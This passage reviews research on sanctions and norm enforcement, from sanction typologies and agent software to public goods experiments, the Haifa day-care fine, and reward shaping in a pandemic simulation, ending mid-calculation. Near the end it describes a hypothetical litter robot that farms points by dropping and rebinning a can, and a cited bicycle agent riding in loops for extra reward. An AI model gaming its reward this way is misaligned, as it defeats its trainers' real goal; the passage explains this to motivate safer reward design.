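### Choosing a sanction

John and Joseph can choose one of these reactions, combine several or do nothing, which is why Nardin and colleagues describe sanctions as "loosely coupled" to norms. Many formal models couple them more tightly. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025), a work on the logic of norms, defines a sanctioning norm as a triple (φ, A, S), meaning that if agents take one of the joint actions in A while the condition φ holds, the sanctions in S follow. This makes the consequences of a violation predictable, but John could then forgive Mary only if whoever wrote the rule had foreseen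 her excuse and included it in φ.

Nardin and colleagues also stress that the sanctioner weighs the circumstances. Hardware failures are hard to predict, and Mary has been conscientious in the past, so her neighbours may let the matter go. They might also consider what each reaction is likely to achieve. If Mary didn't know panels need servicing, advice could do more good than a demand for money.

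Psychological experiments suggest that people weigh such factors, though not always the ones they name. Nardin and colleagues cite Petersen and colleagues, who found that people based the severity of a sanction on the seriousness of the offence, but that their decision whether to sanction at all also depended on the offender's value to them. They also cite Carlsmith, who found that people favour deterrence when they write rules but mainly retribution when they pass sentence. The likely effect of a sanction may therefore influence real decisions less than the typology's designers would like.

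Lost trust and gossip sanction Mary only by affecting whether other agents later choose her as a partner. Trust researchers distinguish between image, what one agent believes about another from their own dealings, and reputation, an evaluation that circulates in a group. Reputation has a wider effect, since people who have never dealt with Mary can avoid her too. But it depends on honest reports, which self-interested agents have no built-in reason to provide. Reputation can also serve two purposes, a distinction Nardin and colleagues take from Dellarocas. Ratings on eBay deter sellers from cheating, while ratings on TripAdvisor mainly show travellers what to expect. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* warns that informal judgments among AI agents can come to resemble institutional rules and, without oversight, may shut out agents that do not conform.

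### Posner and Rasmusen's list

The judge Richard Posner and the economist Eric Rasmusen offer an older classification in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (1999). They list six sanctions and imagine a drunk driver who suffers all of them after he hits a bus and kills a child.

| Sanction | What happens to the driver | How Nardin and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|
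| Automatic | He wrecks his car | Not a sanction |
| Guilt | He feels guilty | Self-directed punishment |
| Shame | He knows his neighbours look down on him | Self-directed punishment |
| Informational | His employer discovers that he is an alcoholic | Not a sanction |
| Bilateral costly | The child's parents condemn him | Other-directed punishment |
| Multilateral costly | The whole community ostracises him | Other-directed punishment |

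Other people impose the two costly kinds of sanction at a loss to themselves. Nardin and colleagues are inconsistent about which sanctions are noticeable. They classify Mary's guilt as noticeable but guilt on this list as unnoticeable. They also call bilateral costly sanctions unnoticeable, although one of Posner and Rasmusen's examples is a jealous husband who shoots an adulterer.

Posner and Rasmusen show that guilt can work through what others know about a person, as well as by directly lowering her payoff. In their example, a young woman applies for a job that is worth 40 to her. Her work is worth 50 to the employer, who gains 10 if she is honest. She could steal 30 without detection, which would leave the employer with −20 and her with 70 − G, where G is the pain of guilt. If G is less than 30, she would steal, so an employer who can judge her character won't hire her, and she gets nothing.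 If G is more than 30, she would stay honest, so she gets the job and the 40. In that case she never feels guilt, and she benefits from her conscience only because the employer knows she has one.

Guilt is harmless in this example because it prevents every theft. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2026) point out that when some people still break a law, their guilt and shame can add to the law's social costs.

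Posner and Rasmusen also describe sanctions that take almost nothing from the offender. A professor whose arrest for visiting a prostitute becomes public may feel ashamed even if no colleague mentions it, because their silence shows what they think. Later simulations model implicit signs of this kind as "hints" and explicit messages as "tells". Among multilateral sanctions, the dirty look is mild. Posner and Rasmusen find it remarkable that people are so sensitive to disapproval, even from strangers who threaten nothing. They think dirty looks work only when people have little to gain by breaking the norm. Ostracism is severe, and it is effective among the Amish, whose community is isolated and hard to leave. Corsicans ostracized anyone who refused to avenge an injury, which makes their vengeance code a real-world example of a metanorm.

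Nardin and colleagues have good reason to reject automatic sanctions, which nobody imposes. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson also leaves them out of his classification. Rasmusen's later *Norms in Law and Economics* takes a similar view, defining norms as regular behaviour that rests at least partly on attitudes about what is right. A driving convention that people followed only to avoid crashes would not be a norm under this definition.

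Their case against informational sanctions is weaker. They argue that revealing something unwelcome about oneself is not a reaction, which is true of the revelation itself. But a student who wears casual clothes to a job interview, and so unintentionally shows that he doesn't much care about getting the job, loses something only when the employer reacts by turning him down. Posner and Rasmusen have such reactions in mind when they write about people who avoid someone whose violation shows him to be unreliable.

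A better reason to exclude informational sanctions is that they need not aim at compliance. Posner and Rasmusen imagine an employer who can't tell steady workers from wild ones but can see who is married. Suppose a steady worker produces 100 and a wild one 80, and a wild worker would dislike marriage as much as losing 30 in pay. If only steady workers marry, competing employers pay married workers 100 and single ones 80. At those wages, steady workers marry because they enjoy it, and wild workers stay single because marrying would raise their pay by only 20. Single workers earn less, even though employers don't care whether anyone marries and aren't trying to uphold a norm.

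If Nardin and colleagues applied this test consistently, they would have to drop some of their own examples. John and Joseph might trust Mary less only to protect themselves from another loss. In another case, John leaves the pool because his mother has had a heart attack, and finds a friend to replace him. Joseph and Mary accept that he was justified but may still decide not to form a pool with him again. Nardin and colleagues count this decision as a sanction, although it is hard to see what norm it would teach John to follow. The test is defensible, but it sorts cases of lost trust by motives that an observer may be unable to see.

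In these cases, someone who avoids an unreliable partner gains by doing so, unlike Axelrod's punishers, so Posner and Rasmusen describe the enforcer's cost as negative. Second-order free-riding doesn't arise, because nobody would want to leave this kind of enforcement to others. A simulation in which agents can't choose their partners may therefore make norms look harder to sustain than they are.

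### From violation to sanction

Nardin and colleagues also describe how a violation or an act of compliance leads to a sanction. A detector notices the act, and an evaluator decides whether and how to react. An executor carries out the decision, a controller watches what happens afterwards, and a legislator changes the rules based on the results. One agent can perform all five roles, or several can share them, as when a judge passes sentence and the police carry it out.

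The agents use two records. De Jure contains the written norms and sanctions and shows which sanctions may follow which acts. De Facto contains the violations that agents observed, the sanctions they applied and how well those sanctions worked. The two records can differ, for instance if the rules provide for a fine that nobody imposes. The legislator can then change the written rules to bring them closer to practice.

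In Mary's case, John has dealt with her before and treats the breakdown as an exception. Joseph has never dealt with her, so he looks at how others usually respond to such a failure and decides to tell people that she is unreliable. He then checks whether this has kept her from finding new partners. If it has, he gives gossip a higher value as a response to that kind of fault. But he has learned only that the gossip hurt Mary. To learn whether it promoted compliance, he would have to check whether she now services her panel.

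The model is also limited for studying how norms emerge, because the detector recognises only norms in the written record. If the neighbours gradually came to expect one another to clean their panels before a vacation, no detector could report a violation until a legislator had added that norm to the record. Without a legislator, the process can only enforce existing norms.

### Putting the typology into software

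Programmers have since built parts of this process into software agents. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, present NPL(s), a programming language in which the rules for sanctions are separate from the norms. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule declares a fine of 20. A second norm multiplies the fine by 10 and gives Bob two seconds to impose the resulting 200. If he doesn't, another rule calls for his removal from the system. Bob faces a sanction for failing to sanction, as in Axelrod's metanorms game, except that here a programmer wrote the metanorm. The language only works out which sanctions are due, and an agent or another part of the system has to carry them out.

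Yan and colleagues apply NPL(s) to a laboratory yogurt plant, where bottles get the wrong amount of liquid if a valve agent misestimates the flow. *Increasing Robustness of Agents' Decision-Making in Production Automation using Sanctioning* (Land, Nardin and Vogel-Heuser, 2023) had already introduced sanctions into a production plant against such errors and against agents that try to take every task. In the NPL(s) version, a valve with a poor record must correct its estimate, and after three violations in a row it must start a cleaning procedure. After five, the plant can stop sending orders to the filling station or request a repair by a human.

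Most of these sanctions repair or bypass a faulty machine, so they can work even if the valve has no preferences for a penalty to influence. Yan and colleagues label all of them negative, including the correction of the estimate, which is meant as guidance. Nardin and colleagues label the advice to Mary positive, so even researchers doing closely related work apply the typology differently.

The yogurt agents have no controller or legislator, and Yan and colleagues left testing their performance in the real plant to future work. A later paper by Yan, Nardin and colleagues, *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, treats adapting the rules as a separate capability, alongside preventing violations and enforcing norms. Yan's *Self-Adaptive Regulation Mechanisms for a Trustworthy and Sustainable Industry of the Future* (2025) addresses the same problem in industrial systems.

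*Gavel* (De Lima, Nardin and Sichman, 2019) presents another program based on the typology. The program records all six dimensions for every sanction, and the paper tests it in a simulated public goods game where agents can choose between penalties and gossip. The game has 400 agents in random groups of five. Each agent starts with 50 tokens and can contribute one per round to a pot that triples. A quarter of the agents always contribute and a quarter never do, and none of these agents sanction anyone. Another quarter always contribute and may sanction free-riders if their group contains enough of them. The rest also sanction in such groups, but free-ride while doing so.

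A penalty takes 2 or 5 tokens from the free-rider and 0.2 or 1 from the punisher. Gossip is free, but each agent can send only a limited number of messages per round. Agents whose tokens fall below zero leave the game. In one version, sanctioners choose randomly between a penalty and gossip, and in the other they consider the free-rider's reputation. De Lima and colleagues ran each setting ten times for 100 rounds and measured the share of agents that contributed.

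| How agents choose the sanction | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | No more than 70% contribute | 100%, from about round 70 |
| By reputation | 100% | 100%, earlier than with random choice |

De Lima and colleagues conclude that agents cooperate more when they can reason about sanctions. But the agents that consider reputation probably also punish more. They draw a random number between 0 and 1, impose a penalty if the free-rider's reputation is below it, and gossip otherwise. The reputation of an agent that never contributes should soon approach 0, so these agents would punish it nearly every time, while agents that choose at random would punish it only half the time. The extra penalties alone may explain the greater cooperation.

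De Lima and colleagues attribute the 100 per cent cooperation rate under random choice to free-riders dropping out. These agents never contribute and can't learn to, so the game can eliminate them but not change their behaviour. If all four others in its group contribute, a free-rider gets 2.4 tokens in a round. A single penalty of 2 leaves it with a small gain, while a penalty of 5 pushes it towards bankruptcy.

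Igor de Lima's master's thesis, *GAVEL* (2019), compares agents that can choose between material and social sanctions with agents that can only impose penalties, a comparison missing from the published test. The two groups cooperated about as much, but the agents with a choice ended up wealthier. In the published version, each penalty destroys between 2.2 and 6 tokens in total and gossip destroys none, so agents that replace some penalties with gossip should keep more of their wealth. The thesis is evidence that a wider choice of sanctions can reduce the wealth lost in maintaining cooperation, but not that it increases compliance. This benefit would shrink if gossip took effort or if some of it were false, but the published model assumes that gossip is effortless and always true.

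## Among people, does a sanction work through its cost or through its message?

In a simulation, the programmer decides how an agent responds to gossip, advice or a lost token. To learn how people respond, economists have had students play the public goods game for real money and varied what players could do to one another after each round. When one player pays to reduce another's earnings, the target loses money and learns that someone disapproves, so either could explain a change in behaviour. Experiments that separate the two suggest that both matter. People contribute more when others can express disapproval, even without penalties, but the increase lasts longer when others can also impose penalties.

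### Paying to punish strangers

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had groups play six rounds without punishment and then six with it. The groups changed after every round, and players knew they would never meet the same person twice. Contributions fell in the rounds without punishment and rose quickly once players could punish.

Players who cared only about their own earnings would not have punished anyone. A punisher loses money, and if the target then contributes more, only strangers in later rounds benefit. Fehr and Gächter therefore called such punishment altruistic. If nobody were willing to punish, there would be no threat and nobody would have a reason to contribute. Selection pushed the agents in Axelrod's norms game towards this outcome, but enough of the human players were willing to pay to punish others.

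The result does not show why the targets and the other players contributed more. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) set out two hypotheses in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*. The first is that contributions rise because players can reduce one another's earnings, which may lead them to expect that free-riding will no longer pay. The second is that contributions rise because players can express disapproval, which people may dislike receiving or may take as a warning.

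### Disapproval that costs nothing

To compare the two, Masclet and colleagues ran 11 sessions with students at Purdue University in the United States and at a university in Lyon. Groups of four played 30 rounds in three blocks of ten, with the same payoffs as in the earlier worked example. Players could sanction one another only in the second block.

In 12 of the groups, each player could give every other player 0 to 10 points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth and also reduced the giver's earnings. In 11 other groups, points did not affect anyone's earnings. The instructions for both versions stressed that points expressed disapproval, so the versions differed only in whether points affected earnings.

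| Sanction available in rounds 11–20 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Points that reduce earnings | 6.03 | 11.14 |
| Points that cost nothing | 6.55 | 8.97 |

Free disapproval raised contributions by 2.4 tokens, almost half the 5.1-token increase with penalties. The two versions did equally well for the first five rounds. The groups with penalties then pulled ahead, and their lead was statistically significant by round 20. In the last block, when nobody could give points, contributions fell in all 23 groups and ended up at similar levels in both versions.

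Players earned no more with penalties than with free disapproval points. In rounds 11 to 15, groups with free points earned more, because they contributed about as much as the penalty groups and lost nothing to punishment. In rounds 16 to 20, both kinds of group earned about the same, because the extra contributions in the penalty groups roughly offset the penalties.

Even free points may have carried a threat of losing money, because in a group that stays together, a player who disapproves of someone's contribution may also contribute less in the next round. In three of the 11 sessions, Masclet and colleagues therefore kept the points free but changed the groups every round after the first ten rounds. Contributions in rounds 11 to 20 averaged only 4.97 tokens, although these players had contributed no less than the others in the first ten rounds. Much of the effect of free disapproval therefore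 seems to depend on meeting the same people again. But even among strangers, players who had contributed less than average raised their contributions more if they had received more points. They had little to fear from people they would not meet in the next round, so shame is a plausible explanation. Masclet and colleagues call this a conjecture, since something else correlated with the number of points could be the cause.

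A single penalty point was enough for the average target to contribute more in the next round. It took more than 15 free points out of a possible 30 to have the same effect, and no single player could give that many. Masclet and colleagues suggest that one determined punisher can keep contributions up, whereas disapproval works only when the target sees that several people share it. Another possible reason is that players gave free points so liberally that nearly everyone received some, so a few points may have looked like a good rating.

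Players who had contributed more than average tended to contribute less after being penalized, perhaps to get back at the punishers. Free disapproval did not have this side effect.

### Showing the offender that there is a norm

A player who receives a disapproval point has to work out what the other player wanted. Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte (2010), in *A cognitive model of punishment*, argue that people who harm an offender can be trying to change different things in the offender's mind. They distinguish revenge, punishment and sanction.

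Suppose Tom keeps parking in Anna's space and she lets the air out of his tyres. If she wants revenge, she wants him to suffer, and she wants him and the neighbours to see that she won't put up with such treatment. She doesn't have to care what he does next. If she wants to punish him, she is trying to make him believe that she will do it again if he parks there again. Since he already wants to avoid flat tyres, this belief gives him a new goal, to stay out of her space.

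When Anna sanctions Tom, in Giardini and colleagues' sense of the word, she tries to give him two other beliefs: that the street has a norm against taking other people's spaces, and that he has broken it. She hopes he will then want to comply because it is the norm. This is close to the narrow sense of "sanction" that Villatoro and colleagues used in 2011.

If Tom fears only Anna, he may take her space when she is away, or take someone else's. If he has accepted the norm, he should do neither, and he may object when another driver does. Giardini and colleagues therefore expect people to comply more reliably after a sanction than after mere punishment, and the group to devote fewer resources to enforcement. They also allow for a mixed case, in which Tom recognises the norm but follows it only to avoid trouble. While Anna is watching, this would look the same as real acceptance.

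Giardini and colleagues had no data on these predictions in 2010 and proposed laboratory tests. Their model describes what the person imposing the penalty intends, but not whether the offender draws the intended conclusion.

### Penalties, messages and both together

Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, tested this with 144 students at the University of Valencia. They divided the students into 36 groups of four, with 12 groups in each of three treatments. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and as in the earlier experiment, players could react to one another only in rounds 11 to 20.

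In the first treatment, players could impose penalties. A player could give each of the others up to 10 points, and each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. In the second, players could send a message that stated how many tokens one should contribute and gave one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences for the receiver. Messages were free for both sides. In the third, players could do both.

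| Available in rounds 11–20 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Penalties | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

In rounds 16 to 20, players who could both send messages and impose penalties contributed 36 per cent more than those who could only impose penalties and 46 per cent more than those who could only send messages. Over the first five rounds, however, players with only messages contributed as much as those with both, and somewhat more than those with only penalties. After that, players who could only send messages began to ignore them, while contributions held up in the groups that could do both. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that communicating a norm starts cooperation and that penalties maintain it.

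They also claim that messages and penalties work better together than apart. The average contributions give only modest support for this, because the groups with penalties alone started about two tokens lower than the rest. Between the start and rounds 16 to 20, contributions rose by 1.6 tokens with messages, 4.4 with penalties and 6.2 with both, so the combined increase is close to the sum of the separate ones. With 12 groups in each treatment, chance could also account for part of the difference. A test across all three treatments in rounds 16 to 20 gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

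The stronger reason to combine penalties with messages is that players lose less money to penalties. Players with penalties alone assigned an average of 1.24 penalty points each per round, while those who could also send messages assigned 0.16. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so penalties destroyed about 5 tokens per player per round without messages and less than 1 with them. As a result, players with both options earned 31 per cent more over the ten rounds than players with penalties alone. Only players with both options earned more than they had before they could sanction anyone.

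The last ten rounds come close to the test that Anna and Tom would need, because nobody could punish or send messages any more. Players who had used penalties alone now contributed 3.75 tokens, less than at the start, while those who had used both penalties and messages contributed 9.08, slightly more than at the start. One would expect this if the second group had learned a norm and the first had only learned to avoid fines. But contributions were falling in every treatment, so the norm was not secure. A simpler explanation is that many people contribute when they expect others to, and players whose group had been contributing 14 tokens had good reason to expect a lot from one another.

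It is also hard to say which part of the message mattered, since it contained a number, a reason and sometimes a threat. The number alone would help a group settle on a target. Penalties do this poorly, because a player who loses 6 tokens has to guess how large a contribution would have been enough. The threat probably mattered less, because even in the combined treatment, where players could have carried it out, they relied mostly on the argument that everyone would be better off. Senders who asked for high contributions also tended to contribute a lot themselves, which may have made their requests more persuasive.

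Andrighetto and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments. In the first, Noussair and Tucker gave players both penalties and free disapproval points. Contributions rose more than with either alone, but the penalties still reduced the group's earnings. Stating what people should do may therefore reduce the need for punishment more than expressing disapproval of what they did, although this experiment and the one in Valencia differ in other ways. In the second, Janssen and colleagues let players talk freely and set their own fines, and cooperation lasted less well after communication with punishment than after communication alone, the opposite of the result in Valencia. The order in which players got these options affected the outcome, which may partly explain the difference.

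### Agents with two motives

Andrighetto and colleagues then built a simulation of the same game to see whether agents that recognise norms would behave like the students. Each agent contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. Two drives determine how likely an agent is to contribute.

The individual drive makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned high payoffs and less likely to repeat those that earned low ones. The reinforcement learner in the earlier public goods example had only this drive, so it would have responded to the penalties in Valencia and ignored the messages. The normative drive depends on salience, which is how prominent the norm seems to the agent. The agent updates salience every round from what it sees others do and what they communicate. The normative drive always favours contributing, but the individual drive does so only when free-riding would earn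 the agent less. This is the case when the agent expects a penalty, because penalties in this model always exceed the net cost of contributing.

The agents also decide whether to punish and whether to send messages. They are less likely to punish when there are many free-riders, and more likely to send a message when the norm seems salient to them.

With the two drives weighted equally, the simulation produced the same broad pattern as the laboratory. Agents that could only punish got little information about the norm and were guided mostly by payoffs. Agents that could only send messages began by contributing about as much as agents that could do both. But free-riders lost nothing, and as others saw them breaking the norm, it became less salient and agents mostly followed the individual drive. Agents with both options contributed more than the rest and punished less often than agents that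 could only punish. They also kept contributing more after round 20, though their contributions then fell faster than the students' had. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that people who notice cooperation slipping may try for a while to resist it.

The simulation shows that two drives of this kind are enough to produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that people have these drives, because the modellers assumed that messages make a norm more salient and that salience promotes contributing. A model without norms, in which players adjust to what they expect others to contribute, might also fit the data. For designers, the useful part is the running record of how seriously others take the norm, which is how messages affect an agent in this model.

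### Fines at the day-care centre

In Valencia the messages supported the penalties, but a fine with no explanation can lead people to conclusions its designer did not intend. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract included no consequence for lateness.

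After four weeks, six centres chosen at random posted a notice that parents who came more than ten minutes late would be fined 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of a monthly bill of 1,400. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to the market price of the extra care. The centres cancelled the fine after 12 weeks without explanation.

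| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. It dipped to 6.5 cases per centre in the first week of the fine, then climbed to 17 by the fourth. A learner that responded only to payoffs would have been late less often, because being late now cost 10 shekels more.

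Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One does not involve norms. Parents at first don't know what a manager will do if they are late too often, and she might even expel the child, so they limit how often they come late. When she introduces a small fine, they conclude that she is lenient and that nothing worse will happen. Being late is worth more than 10 shekels to them, so they do it more often. Cancelling the fine does not change their minds about her, so they keep coming late. The gradual rise in lateness fits this account, because parents would test her reaction little by little.

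The other explanation is that the fine weakened a norm. Before the fine, parents saw the teacher's staying late without extra pay as a kindness that they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy as often as they liked without feeling guilty. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that once people see something as a commodity, they go on seeing it that way. They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not very elegant.

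On both accounts, what parents inferred from the fine affected their behavior more than its cost did. Only the second account involves moral disapproval. In the first, parents are selfish and learn something useful about the manager. Evidence that a penalty works through information is therefore not enough to show that it works through a norm.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted this famous finding. In remarks quoted by the economics site Econlib, he objected that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini then ran a follow-up, reported in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). This time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them, and the researchers recorded each family separately. They again compared six centres that introduced a 10-shekel fine with four that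 did not, now over 18 weeks. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families that had been late most often before the fine.

The effect does not always appear. In survey experiments in 2020, people imagined themselves in the day-care situation and in a similar one about reporting income for tax. They said they would break the rules less if there was a fine, and go back to their earlier behaviour once it ended. People may respond differently to a real fine, so this counts only moderately against the field studies.

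A real fine worked better in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which from January 2013 charged parents who came late to any of its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had designed the scheme with a group that included parents, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by the financial cost of lateness. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child.

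Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features. The town introduced them together, so its experience can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the stiffer penalties. The threat of exclusion would also have kept parents from inferring, as parents in Haifa may have, that a small fine was the worst that could happen. And lateness was already much rarer in Asnières, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups compared with nearly 5 per cent in Haifa before the fine, so the late parents in the two places may have differed.

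Small rewards can backfire in a similar way. In a separate experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid all participants 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. They promised some of them an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including those promised nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini think the mere mention of payment made people see the task as a market exchange, and a poor one at 0.1 shekels per correct answer.

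### Penalties aimed at cooperators

Everyone in the day-care centres knew which behaviour the fine was for, but players in a public goods game may not know why they are being punished. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and nobody learned who had punished them.

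Players in every city punished those who contributed less than they did, and the amount of punishment was fairly similar across cities. The cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In some other cities, including Muscat and Athens, players punished these contributors about as harshly as they punished free-riders.

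| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions rose with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five, contributions did not change significantly. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed, with a correlation of −0.90, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment increased cooperation in games like this one, and it did so again in Boston and Zurich.

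Revenge explains some of this. With all the cities pooled, players who had lost more to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues mention other motives, such as resentment of people who make others look bad, a taste for dominance, or a wish that everyone behave alike. A few punishers may have been trying to get high contributors to give more.

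These results don't prove that the message matters, because antisocial punishment muddles the message and weakens the incentive to contribute at the same time. A player who loses tokens whatever he contributes can't learn a norm from the losses, but a theory based only on cost would predict the same results. A player who withholds all 20 tokens gains 12. If he then receives 5 points and loses 15 tokens, while a full contributor receives 2 points and loses 6, he loses only 9 tokens more to punishment than he would have by contributing, so he is still 3 tokens better off.

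Another result is harder to explain by cost alone. Low contributors raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received in cities with more antisocial punishment. They may have expected to lose tokens whether or not they contributed more. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that they may also have felt less shame, or seen less moral purpose in the penalty.

The researchers compared players' behavior in each city with survey data on how strongly people in that country condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Where condemnation was stronger, players punished free-riders more and cooperators less. They also punished cooperators less where the rule of law was stronger. These correlations come from a small number of countries, each represented by students. They fit the view that penalties work best where people already agree on what deserves punishment. If that is right,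 a group can't rely on penalties alone to create a norm it doesn't yet have.

The punisher's motive can matter too. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders received money for punishing, the people they punished later contributed less to others. They argue that a profit motive makes the penalty harder to read as a sign of what the group expects. People in their experiments did not foresee this and responded by paying for severe punishment, which left their groups worse off.

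### Adding up sanctions or interpreting them

Cost alone does not explain why free disapproval points raised contributions in fixed groups, or why lateness rose in Haifa when it became more expensive. But in the later rounds of both laboratory experiments, people who faced no penalties contributed less than those who faced both penalties and disapproval, which the message alone does not easily explain. Most likely, people use a sanction as evidence about what others expect and what they will do next, and the cost matters partly because it makes this evidence believable. Spending a token on punishment is stronger evidence that a player cares about the norm than sending a free message.

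People may underestimate how much the cost adds. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing a cost to work as well as one that imposes a cost. In the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, the punishment without a cost worked as well for only about five rounds.

If people give sanctions as messages, an agent that merely adds them up can do something very different from what they intended. Suppose someone is training a robot to clear litter from a park. She gives it 2 points whenever it puts a can in the bin and takes away 1 point whenever it drops one on the grass. If the park has ten cans, the robot earns 20 points for binning them all. But it gains another point each time it takes a can out, drops it on the grass and puts it back. It can repeat this indefinitely, so a robot that maximises its points will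 never leave the park clean.

The trainer could close this loophole by taking away 2 points for each dropped can, but she would have to notice it first, and there may be other loopholes. A person praised with the same points would not think of emptying the bin, because he would take them as a sign that she wanted the litter gone.

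## Can hints, messages and explanations establish a norm faster than penalties?

A simple reinforcement learner learns from gains and losses, so it can't learn from a warning that carries no loss. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) therefore converts warnings and signs of disapproval into small gains and losses. In its simulated pandemic, agents that received hints as well as penalties complied slightly more than agents that received only penalties, and far fewer of them died. But the society with hints also differed from the others in other respects, so the hints may not have caused the improvement. In related simulations, agents that explained why they had broken a norm met with less disapproval, but the explanations did little to increase compliance.

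### A pandemic in five societies

Tzeng and colleagues tested Nest, their framework for designing agents, in a simulation with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. At each step an agent goes to its home, a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. It gains 1 point if going there meets its current goal, such as hiking or getting a vaccine, and loses 1 if it doesn't. A healthy agent that meets an infected one has an 80 per cent chance of catching the disease, or 40 per cent if it is vaccinated. The disease starts without symptoms and can become mild, then critical, then fatal. An infected agent is twice as likely to recover if it stays at home. An agent that dies loses 2 points.

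The program starts with a norm that agents with mild or critical symptoms must keep out of the park, the café and the clinic. The agents learn whether to follow this norm rather than inventing it. They judge one another's health by appearance, but a mildly ill agent looks healthy 30 per cent of the time, and a healthy one looks ill 20 per cent of the time.

Tzeng and colleagues illustrate the possible reactions with Becka, who visits a café with symptoms of COVID-19. Alice reports her, and Becka receives a penalty: she has to quarantine. Charlie gives her a tell, saying that people who go out with symptoms end up in quarantine. David gives her a hint by being cold towards her, and she has to work out why. In the simulation, a quarantined agent loses 1 point and stays at home for the next few steps. Agents in the same place can also see these reactions and learn from them.

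The five societies differ in how agents react to a violation:

| Society | Forced quarantine | Other reaction | Guilt and pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | – | – | No |
| Penalty | 38% | – | No |
| Tell | 20% | Tell, 18% | No |
| Emote | 20% | Expressed emotion, 18% | Yes |
| Hint | 20% | Hint, 18% | Yes |

In the Emote and hint societies, agents also lose 0.5 points through guilt when they break the norm and gain 0.5 through pleasure when they keep it. Agents react equally often in the four societies that have reactions, so no society learns more just because its agents react more often. No society relies on tells or hints alone, so the experiment compares frequent penalties with a mixture of penalties and something milder.

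### How a hint becomes a reward

Reward shaping means adding rewards to those of the environment to guide learning. It can go wrong, as with the robot that earned points by emptying the bin and filling it again. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, because it collected the extra reward on every lap.

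In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that one form of shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the agent gains by entering a promising state, it gives back when it leaves, so it earns nothing by going in circles. The shaping can speed up learning, but it leaves the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions, unchanged.

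Tzeng and colleagues use a modified formula:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′)κ − Φ(s, a).

Here Φ is the penalty or reward that a message leads the agent to expect, and κ is the probability the agent assigns to it. κ is set to 0.5 for a tell and 0.3 for a hint, because a hint is harder to interpret.

Suppose that Becka is ill at home, where Φ is 0, and that being ill in the café has a Φ of −1, the cost of a quarantine. The simulation uses a γ of 0.9. If she goes to the café after a tell, the shaping reward is

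0.9 × (−1) × 0.5 − 0 = −0.45.

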